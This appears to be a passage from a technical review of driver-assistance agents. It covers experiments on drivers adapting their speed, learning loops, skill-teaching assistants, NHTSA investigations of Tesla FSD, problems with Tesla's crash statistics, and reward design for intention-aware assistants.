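In the oldest of those studies, from the 1960s, Taylor measured changes in the skin's electrical response in 12 people driving near London. He found about the same average response in busy shopping streets as on fast country roads, and concluded that drivers adjust their speed to keep the risk they feel constant. He admitted that his result would look the same if the skin response had nothing to do with risk. In the second study, people who watched videos of driving rated the task as more difficult when the video ran faster. In the third,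 drivers kept roughly the same minimum time to line crossing in bends of different sharpness.

Melman and colleagues therefore required any quantity that drivers supposedly regulate to stay constant when drivers can choose their speed, and to change with the difficulty of the road when they can't. Their 24 participants, mostly students, drove on lanes 2.0, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.6 metres wide. They drove once at a fixed 90 km/h, once at a fixed 130 km/h and once at whatever speed they liked.

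The researchers scored each measure by how consistently it changed across participants, from 0 (no consistent change) to 1 (the same ordering for everyone). They averaged three such values for the fixed speeds, covering the effect of lane width at each speed and the effect of speed itself. They then subtracted the value for lane width when drivers chose their own speed:

score = average consistency at fixed speeds − consistency at chosen speed

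A quantity that drivers regulated perfectly would score 1.

| Measure | What it stands for | Fixed speeds | Chosen speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin response | Felt risk | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Reported effort | Task difficulty | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Time to line crossing | Safety margin | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Steering reversals per second | Steering activity | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

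Participants drove faster on wider lanes, at 92 km/h on the narrowest and 148 km/h on the widest. But none of the first three measures behaved as its theory requires. The skin response barely changed under any condition, perhaps because a simulator poses no real danger or because turning the wheel disturbed the electrodes on the hands. Reported effort fell from 7.0 to 2.3 out of 10 as the lane widened, even though drivers were going faster. Drivers would have had to go 350 to 800 km/h on the wider lanes to bring their time to line crossing down to its level on the narrowest.

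Steering reversals were the best candidate for what drivers hold steady when they choose their own speed. At a fixed 90 km/h, drivers reversed the wheel 0.78 times per second on the narrowest lane and 0.41 times on the widest. When they chose their own speed, the rate fell only from 0.79 to 0.61. Drivers may therefore be regulating how busy their steering is. Melman and colleagues included this as an additional measure, not as one of their three hypotheses, and want larger studies on real roads to test it.

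The experiment varied the lane, not the assistance. In the 2017 experiment, steering activity fell from 0.73 to 0.51 reversals per second with continuous guidance, even though drivers went faster. Part of that fall may have occurred because the motor did some of the steering. Workload also fell, and time to line crossing rose. A designer therefore can't assume that drivers will use all the help to go faster, or calculate in advance how much of it they will use that way. The 11% in the example illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

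### When the agent also learns

The guidance in these experiments followed fixed rules. If the agent learns from the driver, the loop described in the 2020 position paper can develop.

In the example above, guidance reduces felt risk by 10% and the driver speeds up from 90 to 100 km/h. An agent that learns from this drive may record 100 km/h as the driver's preferred speed, the same kind of error as with the recordings from dense traffic. It might then aim for 100 km/h on a road where it can't offer steering guidance, although the driver would choose 90 there.

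This mistake doesn't grow by itself. As long as the guidance stays the same, so does the driver's speed. It grows if the agent responds to faster driving with stronger support. If support reduces felt risk by a fraction s, the driver's speed is

v = 90 / (1 − s)

When the agent raises s from 10% to 20% and then to 30%, the driver's speed rises from 100 to 113 and then to 129 km/h. At each step, both appear to act sensibly. The driver goes at a speed that feels normal, and the agent gives more help to someone who is driving faster.

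An assisted driver has less to do, so recordings of the drive contain fewer of the driver's own decisions. The agent may also treat the lack of corrections as approval. When the agent can't handle a situation, it returns control to a driver who is out of practice and going faster than they would without assistance.

Researchers have measured only some of these links. The 2017 experiment measured the first, in which help leads to faster driving. Field trials, described below, support the claim that drivers pay less attention as they get used to assistance. Petermeijer's simulator study showed how drivers may struggle when guidance suddenly stops. The two links that involve learning have been argued for but not measured. In one, the agent mistakes the adapted behaviour for a preference, and in the other, it responds with more support.

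An agent can weaken the loop by learning only from unassisted driving, as Kia's learning cruise control does. This keeps the agent's immediate influence out of the data, but habits formed with assistance may carry over. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite a 2019 study in which drivers who had used lane keeping assistance continued to take long glances away from the road after returning to manual driving.

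### Weeks and months of use

In the 2017 experiment, each participant had about 13 minutes with each kind of guidance. Melman and colleagues think the increase in speed could be larger in the long run, since trust in assistance develops over weeks or months. It could also shrink as the novelty wears off. A short session can't show which will happen, or whether drivers lose skills or stop using a system that annoys them. George and colleagues likewise say their own experiment could not measure how people adapt over days of exposure.

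In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Disengagement From Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), twenty volunteers drove a Range Rover Evoque or a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The Volvo had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that combined adaptive cruise control with lane centring. The longer volunteers had used partial automation, the more often they took their hands off the wheel, used a phone or handled the car's electronics.

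In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) applied the same analysis to 29 more people in three groups. In the second half of the four weeks, participants were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. In two groups, this behaviour became more common from the first half to the second. The third group did it often from the start, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that these drivers spent much of their time on roads where the system worked well.

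Drivers also adapt to features that are supposed to keep them attentive. Gershon, Haus and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, observed 14 people new to partial automation over a month with Tesla's Autopilot in a 2020 Model 3. The drivers learned the sequence of attention reminders and found periods within it when they could do other things. Drivers can thus learn from the reminders how long they may look away.

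Studies disagree about whether drivers pay less attention when a Level 2 system assists them. A UK government evidence review, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, reports that drivers are less attentive and less aware of the situation with Level 2 systems than in manual driving. But the AAA Foundation's *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers’ experiences and behavior* found signs of a higher workload under Level 2 automation, and suggests that drivers may have been paying more attention to the road. The study tested drivers in experimental sessions before and after a period of everyday driving. People may supervise a car more carefully when a researcher is testing them than on their own commute, which could explain part of the disagreement.

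Field trials need a period of unassisted driving for comparison, because drivers differ so much. Stapel, Happee and colleagues recorded drivers for a month without assistance, then let them use Level 2 automation as they wished for two months. The drivers used it for more than half of their motorway driving. The same design could also test the learning loop if the car adapted to each driver and the researchers recorded how its settings changed.

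### Loss of driving skill

A driver who rarely steers, brakes or parks without help may become worse at doing so. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios held telephone interviews with 60 Australian drivers, aged 19 to 78, whose cars had at least three assistance features. Several participants felt they had become less capable or less confident, especially at parking. "I can't imagine parking without the rear-view camera," one said. Another said his wife had struggled to reverse into a space in a borrowed car with no camera.

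The interviews contain reports of lost skill, but nobody tested the drivers. A camera provides information without steering the car, so the interviews are better evidence of dependence on assistance in general than of dependence on agents that share control. Some participants had little or no experience with the features in their own cars.

### Proximal State Nudging

If assistance can erode skill, a designer could make the agent teach as well as help. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent in *Proximal State Nudging*. They argue that ordinary blending of the driver's and agent's inputs misleads learners. When a driver steers badly and the agent corrects the error, the driver sees the car take the bend well and may conclude that their own steering was good.

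Their method relies on an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, that people learn most from tasks they can manage with help but not yet alone. For each state of the car, meaning its position, direction and speed, the agent estimates

learnability = expected score with assistance − expected score without it

and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented scores out of 100, that a novice gets 95 on a straight alone and 97 with help. In a tight bend the scores are 40 and 85, and in a skid that is already beyond saving they are 5 and 8. The differences are 2, 45 and 3, so the agent treats the bend as the best place to learn.

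A planner then compares several short sequences of future actions. It scores each one by

J = w₁ × average learnability + w₂ × task reward

and carries out the first action of the best sequence before planning again. Both weights were 0.5 in the experiments. In the full method, the agent also reduces its share of authority, a, where learnability is high:

a_new = a × (1 − learnability)

With a normal share of 0.8 and a learnability of 0.75, the agent keeps a share of only 0.2. It guides the driver towards situations they can learn from, then leaves more of the driving to them.

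The formula measures how much assistance improves the result, which is not quite the same as how much the driver can learn. An agent with most of the authority could take a car through a bend that is far beyond a novice's ability, and the difference between the assisted and unassisted scores would be large. The agent also withdraws help where help improves the score most. That may suit an empty practice track, but on a public road it would also put other people at risk.

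Srivastava and colleagues first tested their method on simulated students learning to land a spacecraft in a standard computer game. After 300 attempts, students trained with the method scored higher without help than students trained with any of three other kinds of assistance or with none. They also crashed less during training than students who practised alone.

The researchers then recruited 60 people, mostly university students, for two driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. Thirty drove laps of a two-mile racetrack, and thirty parked between two cars in a 13-metre gap. For each task, one group of ten practised with Proximal State Nudging, another with ordinary blending in which the agent had a share of 0.8, and a third without assistance. The racing groups had two practice laps and the parking groups had four attempts. Everyone drove unassisted before and after practice so that the researchers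 could measure improvement.

The researchers estimated learnability in advance from other novices, using 50 recorded drives for racing and 272 attempts by 17 people for parking, so the estimate did not adapt to each participant.

| Result | Nudging compared with blending | Nudging compared with unassisted practice |
|---|---|---|
| Racing: improvement in lap time | About 5 times as large | Smaller |
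| Racing: smoothness and similarity to an expert | Larger, but not significantly | Larger |
| Racing: collisions during practice | Low in both groups | Less than half as many |
| Parking: improvement from a familiar starting angle | Larger, with weak evidence | Larger, with weak evidence |
| Parking: improvement from a new starting angle | More than 7 times as large | Larger |
| Parking: collisions during practice | More | Less than 60% as many |

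Nudging was a compromise between the two alternatives, but it was not the best on every measure. Unassisted practice improved lap times significantly more. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that those participants focused on lap time and neglected other aspects of good driving. But all participants had been told to complete the lap as quickly as possible, and unassisted practice worked best for that goal. It also led to more collisions, though these do no harm in a simulator. In the parking task, practice was safest with blending, so a driver who only wants to park without hitting anything would be better off with the ordinary assistant.

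An agent designed to help the driver learn can also be misaligned with a driver who just wants to get out of the car, because it may guide the car to a position from which parking is instructive. In the parking experiment, the planner gave every option the same task reward and chose among eight starting positions by learnability alone, so the experiment didn't test how well it balances teaching against performance.

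The ratios of 5 and 7 also warrant some caution. A ratio becomes large when the comparison group's improvement is close to zero, and with ten people in each group, one or two unusual drivers can change an average considerably.

Srivastava and colleagues present their nudging method as a way to reduce skill loss, but they measured novices gaining a skill within about an hour. They did not test whether participants retained the skill, and they call for longer studies of retention. To show that nudging prevents skill loss, researchers would have to follow experienced drivers through months of assisted driving and then test them without assistance.

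## Evidence from driver assistance on public roads

Official investigators of crashes on public roads ask what the car did, whether it warned the driver and who was in control, but they seldom ask whether the car's goal differed from the driver's. Their records can still help distinguish a difference in goals from a perception error if they contain the right details.

### A test with three outcomes

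Suppose that a car with a Level 2 system is doing 100 km/h where the limit is 80. The table gives three possible explanations.

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perception error | The system missed the sign or misread it | A log of what the system detected |
| Difference in goals | The system read the sign and chose 100, but the driver wanted 80 | The log, the planned speed and what the driver wanted |
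| Agreement at others' risk | The system read the sign and chose 100, as the driver wanted | The same, including the driver's settings |

The car behaves identically in all three cases, so a viewer can't distinguish them from a video of the road. A difference in goals can explain the car's behavior only if the car could have done what the driver wanted. If it detected a stopped vehicle too late to brake, its goal may have been fine.

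The test is harder to apply to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, because its single neural network may have no separate step for recognising a red light before deciding how to respond. The traffic light shown on the driver's screen may also differ from what the network responded to.

### Red lights and oncoming lanes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation on 7 October 2025 into traffic violations by cars using FSD. The investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports at the opening, describing 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Of these reports, 44 were complaints to the agency, and the rest came from the media and from crash reports that manufacturers must file under a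 federal order.

Many of the reports concern red lights. In six of the crash reports, a car using FSD entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of these crashes caused injuries. According to some complaints, the system failed to detect the signal correctly, which would be a perception error. But in at least some incidents, the car apparently stopped, then drove on while the light was still red.

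Stopping suggests that the system had detected the red light, but doesn't prove it. The car may have stopped for other traffic, or misread the signal after stopping. Several incidents occurred at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there. An agent whose goal put too little weight on red lights would probably run them in many places, so a cluster at one junction suggests a local cause, such as an unusual signal layout or an error in the map.

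Many other reports describe cars that entered oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn into a road the wrong way. Few drivers would want any of this, so it is unlikely that the systems were doing what their drivers wanted at other people's risk. The reports don't show whether the system missed the markings or detected them and crossed anyway.

NHTSA's main question is whether some manoeuvres are so unexpected that drivers cannot supervise them effectively. Some of the reported lane changes into oncoming traffic gave the driver little notice or opportunity to intervene. Even a driver who immediately disagrees with the car may be unable to correct it in such cases.

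The evidence that could settle the cause is in Tesla's records. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent on 3 December, the agency asked for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline should include:

- how the system classified signals, signs and lane markings, and whether it was right
- whether this conflicted with its map
- the movement it planned and how it indicated this to the driver
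- the driver's steering, braking and accelerator inputs

These details could show whether the system misread a signal or read it correctly but made a bad decision. The list omits the driver's speed profile, which would help show what the driver had asked for.

By then NHTSA had 62 complaints, up from 44. Tesla searched its own records for words that might describe a violation, and 8,313 records still needed manual review, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 15 January. Tesla told the agency that the search had returned many unrelated items, so this figure is not a count of violations. In a second memo with the same title, dated 20 March, NHTSA gave Tesla until 17 April to finish supplying the crash timelines. The investigation was still a preliminary evaluation at that point, and NHTSA had not found a defect.

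Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times, according to Ott in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. Regulators reply that many of the drivers involved in accidents reported no warning before the car behaved erratically. Both statements can be true, because a driver may know the general rule and still have no time to act on it.

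### Glare, fog and dust

A separate investigation provides much clearer evidence of perception errors. NHTSA opened it in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, and moved it to a more advanced stage on 18 March 2026. That day, NHTSA issued two documents titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The one closing the first stage covers about 2.4 million vehicles, and the one opening the next stage covers about 3.2 million.

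The investigation now concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal. FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla added software to detect when conditions such as glare or airborne dust have impaired them. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

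An agent's goals could still affect how it drives in fog. A careful driver slows down because the fog may hide something. An agent might fail to slow because it hasn't detected that its cameras are impaired, or because its reward function puts more weight on progress than on avoiding a hidden obstacle. NHTSA's evidence favours the perception error, since the system apparently had not recognised the poor visibility in time to respond.

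Tesla's own analysis found that an update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In April 2025 the company announced a way of processing camera signals that it said eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA plans to examine six more recent incidents. It also thinks gaps in Tesla's internal data may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

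NHTSA followed up on 2 July 2026 with *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It wrote that the drivers may not have known that the system was impaired, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), the agency also asked about a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Choosing how strongly to alert drivers means setting priorities, because a quieter alert may please them on most trips but leave them less prepared on the few when they need to take over.

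NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (6 August 2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to submit eight of its answers, including the details of each crash. The investigation had already reached engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall.

### The Mad Max speed profile

Selectable speed profiles raise a different problem, because a car that follows its driver's wishes may put other people at risk. Tesla introduced Mad Max, the fastest of its profiles, in October 2025, according to SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. Some drivers then reported on social media that cars using it could exceed the speed limit. NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information, according to Carrier Management (2025), a trade publication for insurers. The formal request for information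 of December 2025 does not list speeding among the alleged defects.

A driving profile can narrow the gap between the car and its driver. If the driver wants to do 100 km/h and the car does 80, a faster profile may remove the difference, but on a road with a limit of 80 it puts the car 20 km/h above the speed that other people are entitled to expect.

The added risk is larger than the numbers suggest. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls steadily with distance. If two cars brake equally hard from the same point, one from 80 km/h and the other from 100, then at the place where the slower car stops, the faster one is still doing

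√(100² − 80²) = 60 km/h

The first car would not harm a pedestrian standing just beyond that place, but the second might kill them. The pedestrian had no part in choosing the profile. A slower profile can instead bring the car closer to what both its driver and other people want.

The agent's goals can also differ from the driver's after the driver chooses a profile. A profile sets speed and lane changes together, so a driver who wants to go fast but stay in one lane may find no setting that fits. A driver who chose a fast profile for the motorway may not want it near a school.

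One owner described the problem in a complaint to NHTSA, reproduced in vindecoder.site's *2026 Tesla Model Y Complaint* (2025). Earlier software had let drivers cap the car's speed at, for example, 10% above the limit. According to the owner, an update removed this cap from the Standard profile, and the car now often speeds on highways and changes lanes aggressively to pass slower vehicles. If the account is accurate, the car and driver differ in their goals, because the car appears to detect the slower traffic but responds in a way the driver dislikes. The complaint is unverified. It appears under forward collision avoidance, so a count of complaints by component could easily miss it.

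A driver's preference cannot explain speeding in a driverless taxi. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The review covers about 1,000 vehicles and four reported incidents, none of them a crash. The agency has not decided whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, possible explanations include a failure to detect the school zone and a goal that puts too little weight on the lower limit.

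### Who is legally responsible

In the United States, the driver of a Level 2 car is fully responsible for driving it and for obeying traffic law. NHTSA said this when it opened the investigation into traffic violations, and again when asked about Mad Max. The driver is therefore responsible even for a manoeuvre the car chose against their wishes.

The manufacturer is still responsible for a defective car, and a court may make the company pay part of the damages. In March 2026 a judge upheld a $243 million verdict that held Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash in 2019, according to Gizmodo's *3 million Teslas get one step closer to a recall*. In that crash, a Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system, hit a parked vehicle at 50 mph.

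Holding drivers responsible assumes that they supervise the system. Tesla's manuals require hands on the wheel and constant attention. In 2025 Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Tesla how it reconciled these requirements with public statements that an update would reduce the need for attention. She also feared that a new function would encourage drowsy drivers, who cannot supervise the system well, to use Full Self-Driving (FSD).

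### Takeovers and switched-off assistance

Most disagreements between driver and car end without a crash. The driver brakes, steers or switches the assistance off, and no report reaches a regulator. If records of these interventions included the driver's reasons, they would be better evidence than crash reports of differences in goals.

The reasons matter because the same action can have several causes. A driver may brake because the car missed a hazard, because it followed more closely than they like, or because they decided to stop for coffee. Someone who switches off speed assistance may object to the speed it chooses or to its alerts. Usage figures such as those of Stapel and colleagues can't show how often people drove manually because they disagreed with the system. The four-week trials by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety provide more evidence about misuse than about disagreement.

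An override may not reflect the driver's preference. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. Local authorities first reported that the assistance system had been active. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary investigation found that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. The driver said he had passed out. If so, an agent that treated the override as a deliberate choice would wrongly learn that he wanted to accelerate.

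NHTSA has asked Tesla for some of the missing data. Its July 2026 request covers monthly mileage since July 2024, divided between FSD, other assistance and manual driving. Its December 2025 request also covers the number of days and miles with FSD active, inactive or suspended. These figures would show how much people use the system, but not how often they take over on uneventful trips or why. To find that out, researchers would need to record ordinary drives and ask drivers about each intervention soon afterwards.

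### What the crash figures cannot establish

Complaints can reveal that a problem exists but not how common it is, because owners choose whether to write and news of an investigation may prompt more of them to do so. The rise from 44 to 62 complaints between October and December 2025 may therefore reflect publicity as well as more violations.

Company statistics cover enormous distances but depend on choices the company makes. On 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims that FSD is up to ten times safer than human driving. Their letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) draws on a Reuters investigation and objects to several of those choices.

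Tesla's safety comparison used two different definitions of a crash. Tesla counted crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag, but compared them with federal figures for crashes after which a vehicle was towed away, a broader category that includes many milder crashes. If, hypothetically, every car had one airbag crash and three tow-away crashes per million miles, Tesla's method would make its cars look three times as safe as the others, even though they all crash equally often.

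Tesla also compared its cars with the whole American fleet, which is older on average and has fewer modern safety features. Part of any advantage may therefore come from features that new cars of other makes also have.

The time window for attributing a crash to driver assistance matters most when the driver and the car conflict. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active at impact or within the five seconds before it, while the federal reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes over six seconds before hitting it, Tesla would not attribute the crash to FSD. A longer window, however, includes more crashes that the driver caused after taking over, and neither window identifies the cause of a crash.

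The senators add that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, so Tesla's automatic data may miss some of the worst cases. Senator Markey's office asked NHTSA to reply by 6 July 2026. The letter makes a political case for more regulation, but its objections to the method are specific and valid regardless. They show that Tesla's figures don't support its claims, but they don't show that FSD is more dangerous than an unassisted driver.

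NHTSA's crash data can't settle the matter either. The federal order does not require manufacturers to report the distance their cars travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the data. The data also leaves out near misses and traffic violations that didn't lead to a crash. According to the senators, Tesla is the only company that regularly has details of its crashes redacted as confidential. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) identified three further deadly crashes from federal records and raised the same concern about redactions. A report that Autopilot or FSD was active does not establish that it caused the crash, or even which of the two systems was in use.

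Even a complete and fair crash rate would measure the driver and the system together. A system can often make bad choices and still have few crashes if its drivers are good at correcting it. Many differences between the drivers' goals and the system's would then never appear in the crash figures.

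## Inferring the driver's intention before assisting

Crash records seldom show what the driver intended, but an agent in the car can try to estimate it during the drive from the driver's steering and pedal use and the road ahead. The agent assigns a probability to each manoeuvre on a list and updates it as the driver acts. The more probable one manoeuvre is compared with the others, the more the agent helps with it.

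### One update on the lorry example

Suppose the car is approaching the lorry at 90 km/h and the agent's list has two entries, passing and staying behind. This driver passes one lorry in five on such roads, so the agent starts with a probability of 20% for passing. The driver then moves to the left of the lane without braking. With invented numbers, the driver does this 60% of the time when about to pass and 10% of the time when staying behind. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the observed action, then divides by the total:

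P(pass) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%

If the driver then glances in the mirror, and the glance is also six times as likely before passing, the same calculation gives 90%. That figure is right only if the glance adds new information. Many drivers drift and check the mirror as parts of one movement, so an agent that counts both in full will overestimate the chance that the driver intends to pass.

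The probabilities of 60% and 10% can come from a model of the person. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) estimated which object a person wanted to reach with a joystick-controlled robot arm. It used the exponential rule from inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns higher probability to actions that better serve a goal.

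They measured confidence as the highest probability minus the lowest. With two possible intentions, this is 0.2 when the likelier one has a probability of 60% and 0.8 when it has a probability of 90%. An agent could use this number as its share of authority, a, and so leave most of the steering to the driver until the evidence is strong. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) describes this kind of blending for robot arms, with a weight that rises with confidence. One of its interfaces draws a box around the object the robot estimates to be the target, so the user can see when the estimate is wrong.

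### Acting at 60% or waiting

Whether 60% is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. The table gives invented costs for three actions the agent could take in the next second, and the expected cost of each when the probability of passing is 60% or 90%.

| Agent's action | Cost if the driver means to pass | Cost if the driver means to stay | Expected cost at 60% | Expected cost at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
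| Speed up and steer out | 0 | 40 | 16 | 4 |
| Brake to settle behind the lorry | 20 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Hold speed and lane | 5 | 4 | 4.6 | 4.9 |

At a 60% probability of passing, an agent that helped with the more likely manoeuvre would steer out, which is the worst of the three options. Holding speed and lane is best until that probability reaches about 88%.

The longer the agent waits before helping, the less room the driver has to pass. If the car and an oncoming one are both doing 90 km/h, they approach each other at 50 metres a second, so a three-second delay uses up 150 metres of the clear road the driver meant to pass in. The gap to the lorry shrinks by 17 metres in the same time. Help that arrives this late may push the driver into a pass that is no longer safe.

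Many shared-control systems wait until one goal is nearly certain before assisting. Javdani and colleagues tested such a system in a task where people used the robot arm to pick up bites of food with a fork. It assisted only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold. Their own method uses the calculation in the table to choose the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals, so it could turn the fork the right way and move towards all the bites before it had identified the right one. With this method, people finished faster and used the joystick less. They preferred it for feeding but had no clear preference in a simpler grasping task. Ratings were also mixed in an earlier study, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015), where users described a trade-off between speed and keeping control.

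In driving, fewer actions suit every goal. Holding speed suits both manoeuvres for a second or two, but then the driver has to steer out or brake. The method also assumes that the uncertainty will disappear at the next step, so it never acts just to find out what the person wants. A car could ask, as BMW's assistant does by proposing a lane change, but only if the driver has time to answer.

### How early an intention shows

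Most research on predicting lane changes uses recordings of vehicles seen from outside. An agent in the driver's own car also has the steering and pedal inputs, so these results are only a rough guide to what it could achieve. *Overtake Detection in Trucks Using CAN Bus Signals* (2025) cites a review in which no study predicted a lane change more than 3.5 seconds ahead, and many predicted it at most one second ahead. *DNC-IMM* (Byun and Kong, 2026) reports particularly strong results for predictions two to three seconds ahead on recorded motorway traffic.

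All the methods compared in *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) became more accurate as the manoeuvre approached, so waiting improves the estimate. But some published predictions come too late to be useful. In one standard test, the car may already be almost halfway into the next lane by the time of the prediction, according to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025).

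These studies also tend to define a driver's intention by what the driver does next. In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), a driver intends to change lanes if a lane change occurs within a set time, between one and six seconds. A driver who wants to pass but finds the gap closed therefore counts as wanting to stay in the lane. DeCastro and colleagues had 48 people race another car in a simulator and asked them after each run whether they had tried to pass. Participants had tried in 89% of runs but had completed a clean overtake in only 70%. An agent trained on completed manoeuvres would miss many of the drivers who most needed help.

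### How Dream2Assist learns

DeCastro and colleagues built their system, Dream2Assist, to recognise what a racing driver is trying to do and help with it. They first used reinforcement learning to train synthetic drivers with opposed objectives. A driver trained to pass earns 10 points for every metre gained on the car ahead. A driver trained to stay behind earns 1 point per metre of progress but, when within 50 metres of the other car, loses 2 for every metre gained on it. Closing the gap within that range loses more points than it gains, so this driver hangs back. Two more groups of drivers also try to pass, and earn a bonus for keeping to the other car's left or right.

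Real drivers make mistakes, so the researchers saved copies of each synthetic driver at different stages of training, from early ones that drive badly to the last ones, which drive well. The assistant trained with all of these copies, which stayed fixed while it learned.

The assistant contains a world model, a neural network that keeps a running summary of the drive and predicts what will happen next. This model outputs the driver's intention as well as the car's future movement and the reward. The researchers could train the intention output directly because they knew which objective they had given each driver.

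### The reward and the penalty on interventions

At each step, a tenth of a second long, the assistant receives

r_agent = r_task − |u_agent| + w_r × r_expert(ŷ) + w_u × |u_driver + u_agent − u_expert(ŷ)|

Here ŷ is the inferred intention, and each command u consists of a steering value and a pedal value between −1 and 1. The task term is the same one the synthetic drivers receive.

The second term penalizes interventions by deducting the length of the assistant's command vector, so steering by 0.3 and accelerating by 0.4 loses √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 points. Because the length is not squared, steering by 0.1 for ten steps loses as many points as steering by 1 for one step. Squaring it would make the total penalty for the ten small corrections ten times smaller and encourage the assistant to steer lightly all the time. The unsquared penalty encourages it to do nothing for most of the drive and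 intervene when it matters.

The penalty discourages the assistant from intervening but doesn't limit how strongly it can steer. The car adds the driver's and the assistant's commands and clips the sum to between −1 and 1. If the driver steers 0.6 to the left, the assistant can cancel this completely by steering 0.6 to the right. It loses 0.6 points per step by doing so, and it will do so whenever it gains more than that from the other reward terms.

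The third term rewards the assistant for doing what the driver wants. The researchers trained one expert driver for each objective, and r_expert is the reward that the expert's world model predicts in the current situation. If the inferred intention is wrong, this term rewards the assistant for helping with the opposite manoeuvre. The formula uses only the inferred intention and not its probability, so the reward is the same whether that probability is 60% or 90%.

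The last term compares the combined command with what the expert would do. The printed formula adds this difference, which would reward the assistant for moving away from the expert, but the text describes the reverse. The main experiments avoid the problem by setting w_u to 0 and w_r to 1. When the researchers also included the last term, drivers generally made less progress, and with the last term alone they made almost none on the section with bends.

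### Results on the simulated track

The experiments used two sections of a simulated Californian racetrack, a 370-metre straight beside a concrete wall and a hilly 960-metre section with sharp bends, including a hairpin. The other car replayed a recorded human drive and did not react. The table gives the changes, with standard deviations, when Dream2Assist helped the imperfect drivers, compared with the same drivers alone. The return is the driver's total score under their own objective. A run ends at the first collision, so a change of 0.1 in collisions means about one more or one fewer collision in ten runs.

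| Section and driver's goal | Progress (metres) | Return | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hairpin, pass | +71.8 ± 43.9 | −1.2 ± 3.3 | −0.2 ± 0.2 |
| Hairpin, stay behind | +60.5 ± 49.7 | +0.8 ± 0.4 | +0.1 ± 0.1 |
| Hairpin, keep left | +54.8 ± 60.4 | +1.4 ± 5.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Hairpin, keep right | +27.2 ± 23.1 | +2.2 ± 2.3 | −0.2 ± 0.2 |
| Straight, pass | +6.0 ± 9.1 | −0.4 ± 1.4 | −0.1 ± 0.1 |
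| Straight, stay behind | +57.8 ± 36.4 | −0.1 ± 0.2 | +0.1 ± 0.1 |
| Straight, keep left | +5.0 ± 5.0 | +0.1 ± 0.5 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Straight, keep right | −1.1 ± 31.9 | −2.8 ± 2.4 | +0.2 ± 0.2 |

Drivers got further along the track in seven of the eight conditions, but their return fell in four and collisions rose in three. The assistant helped some drivers much more than others, so many of the spreads are as large as the changes.

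DeCastro and colleagues compared Dream2Assist with two other assistants. One of them, Dreamer, had a similar world model but did not infer intentions. Dream2Assist produced more progress than Dreamer in six of the eight conditions, but each assistant did better in four on the drivers' own return. Inferring the intention should help most on this second measure, so the evidence that Dream2Assist serves different goals is weaker than the evidence that it helps poor drivers get round the track. Its clearest advantage was on the hairpin section with drivers who preferred one side, where it raised the return and Dreamer lowered it.

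The other assistant, which learned by imitation, reduced progress in every condition, though it also reduced collisions in seven. On the straight it sometimes failed to settle on either the left or the right style and stopped moving, which prevents collisions but also prevents progress.

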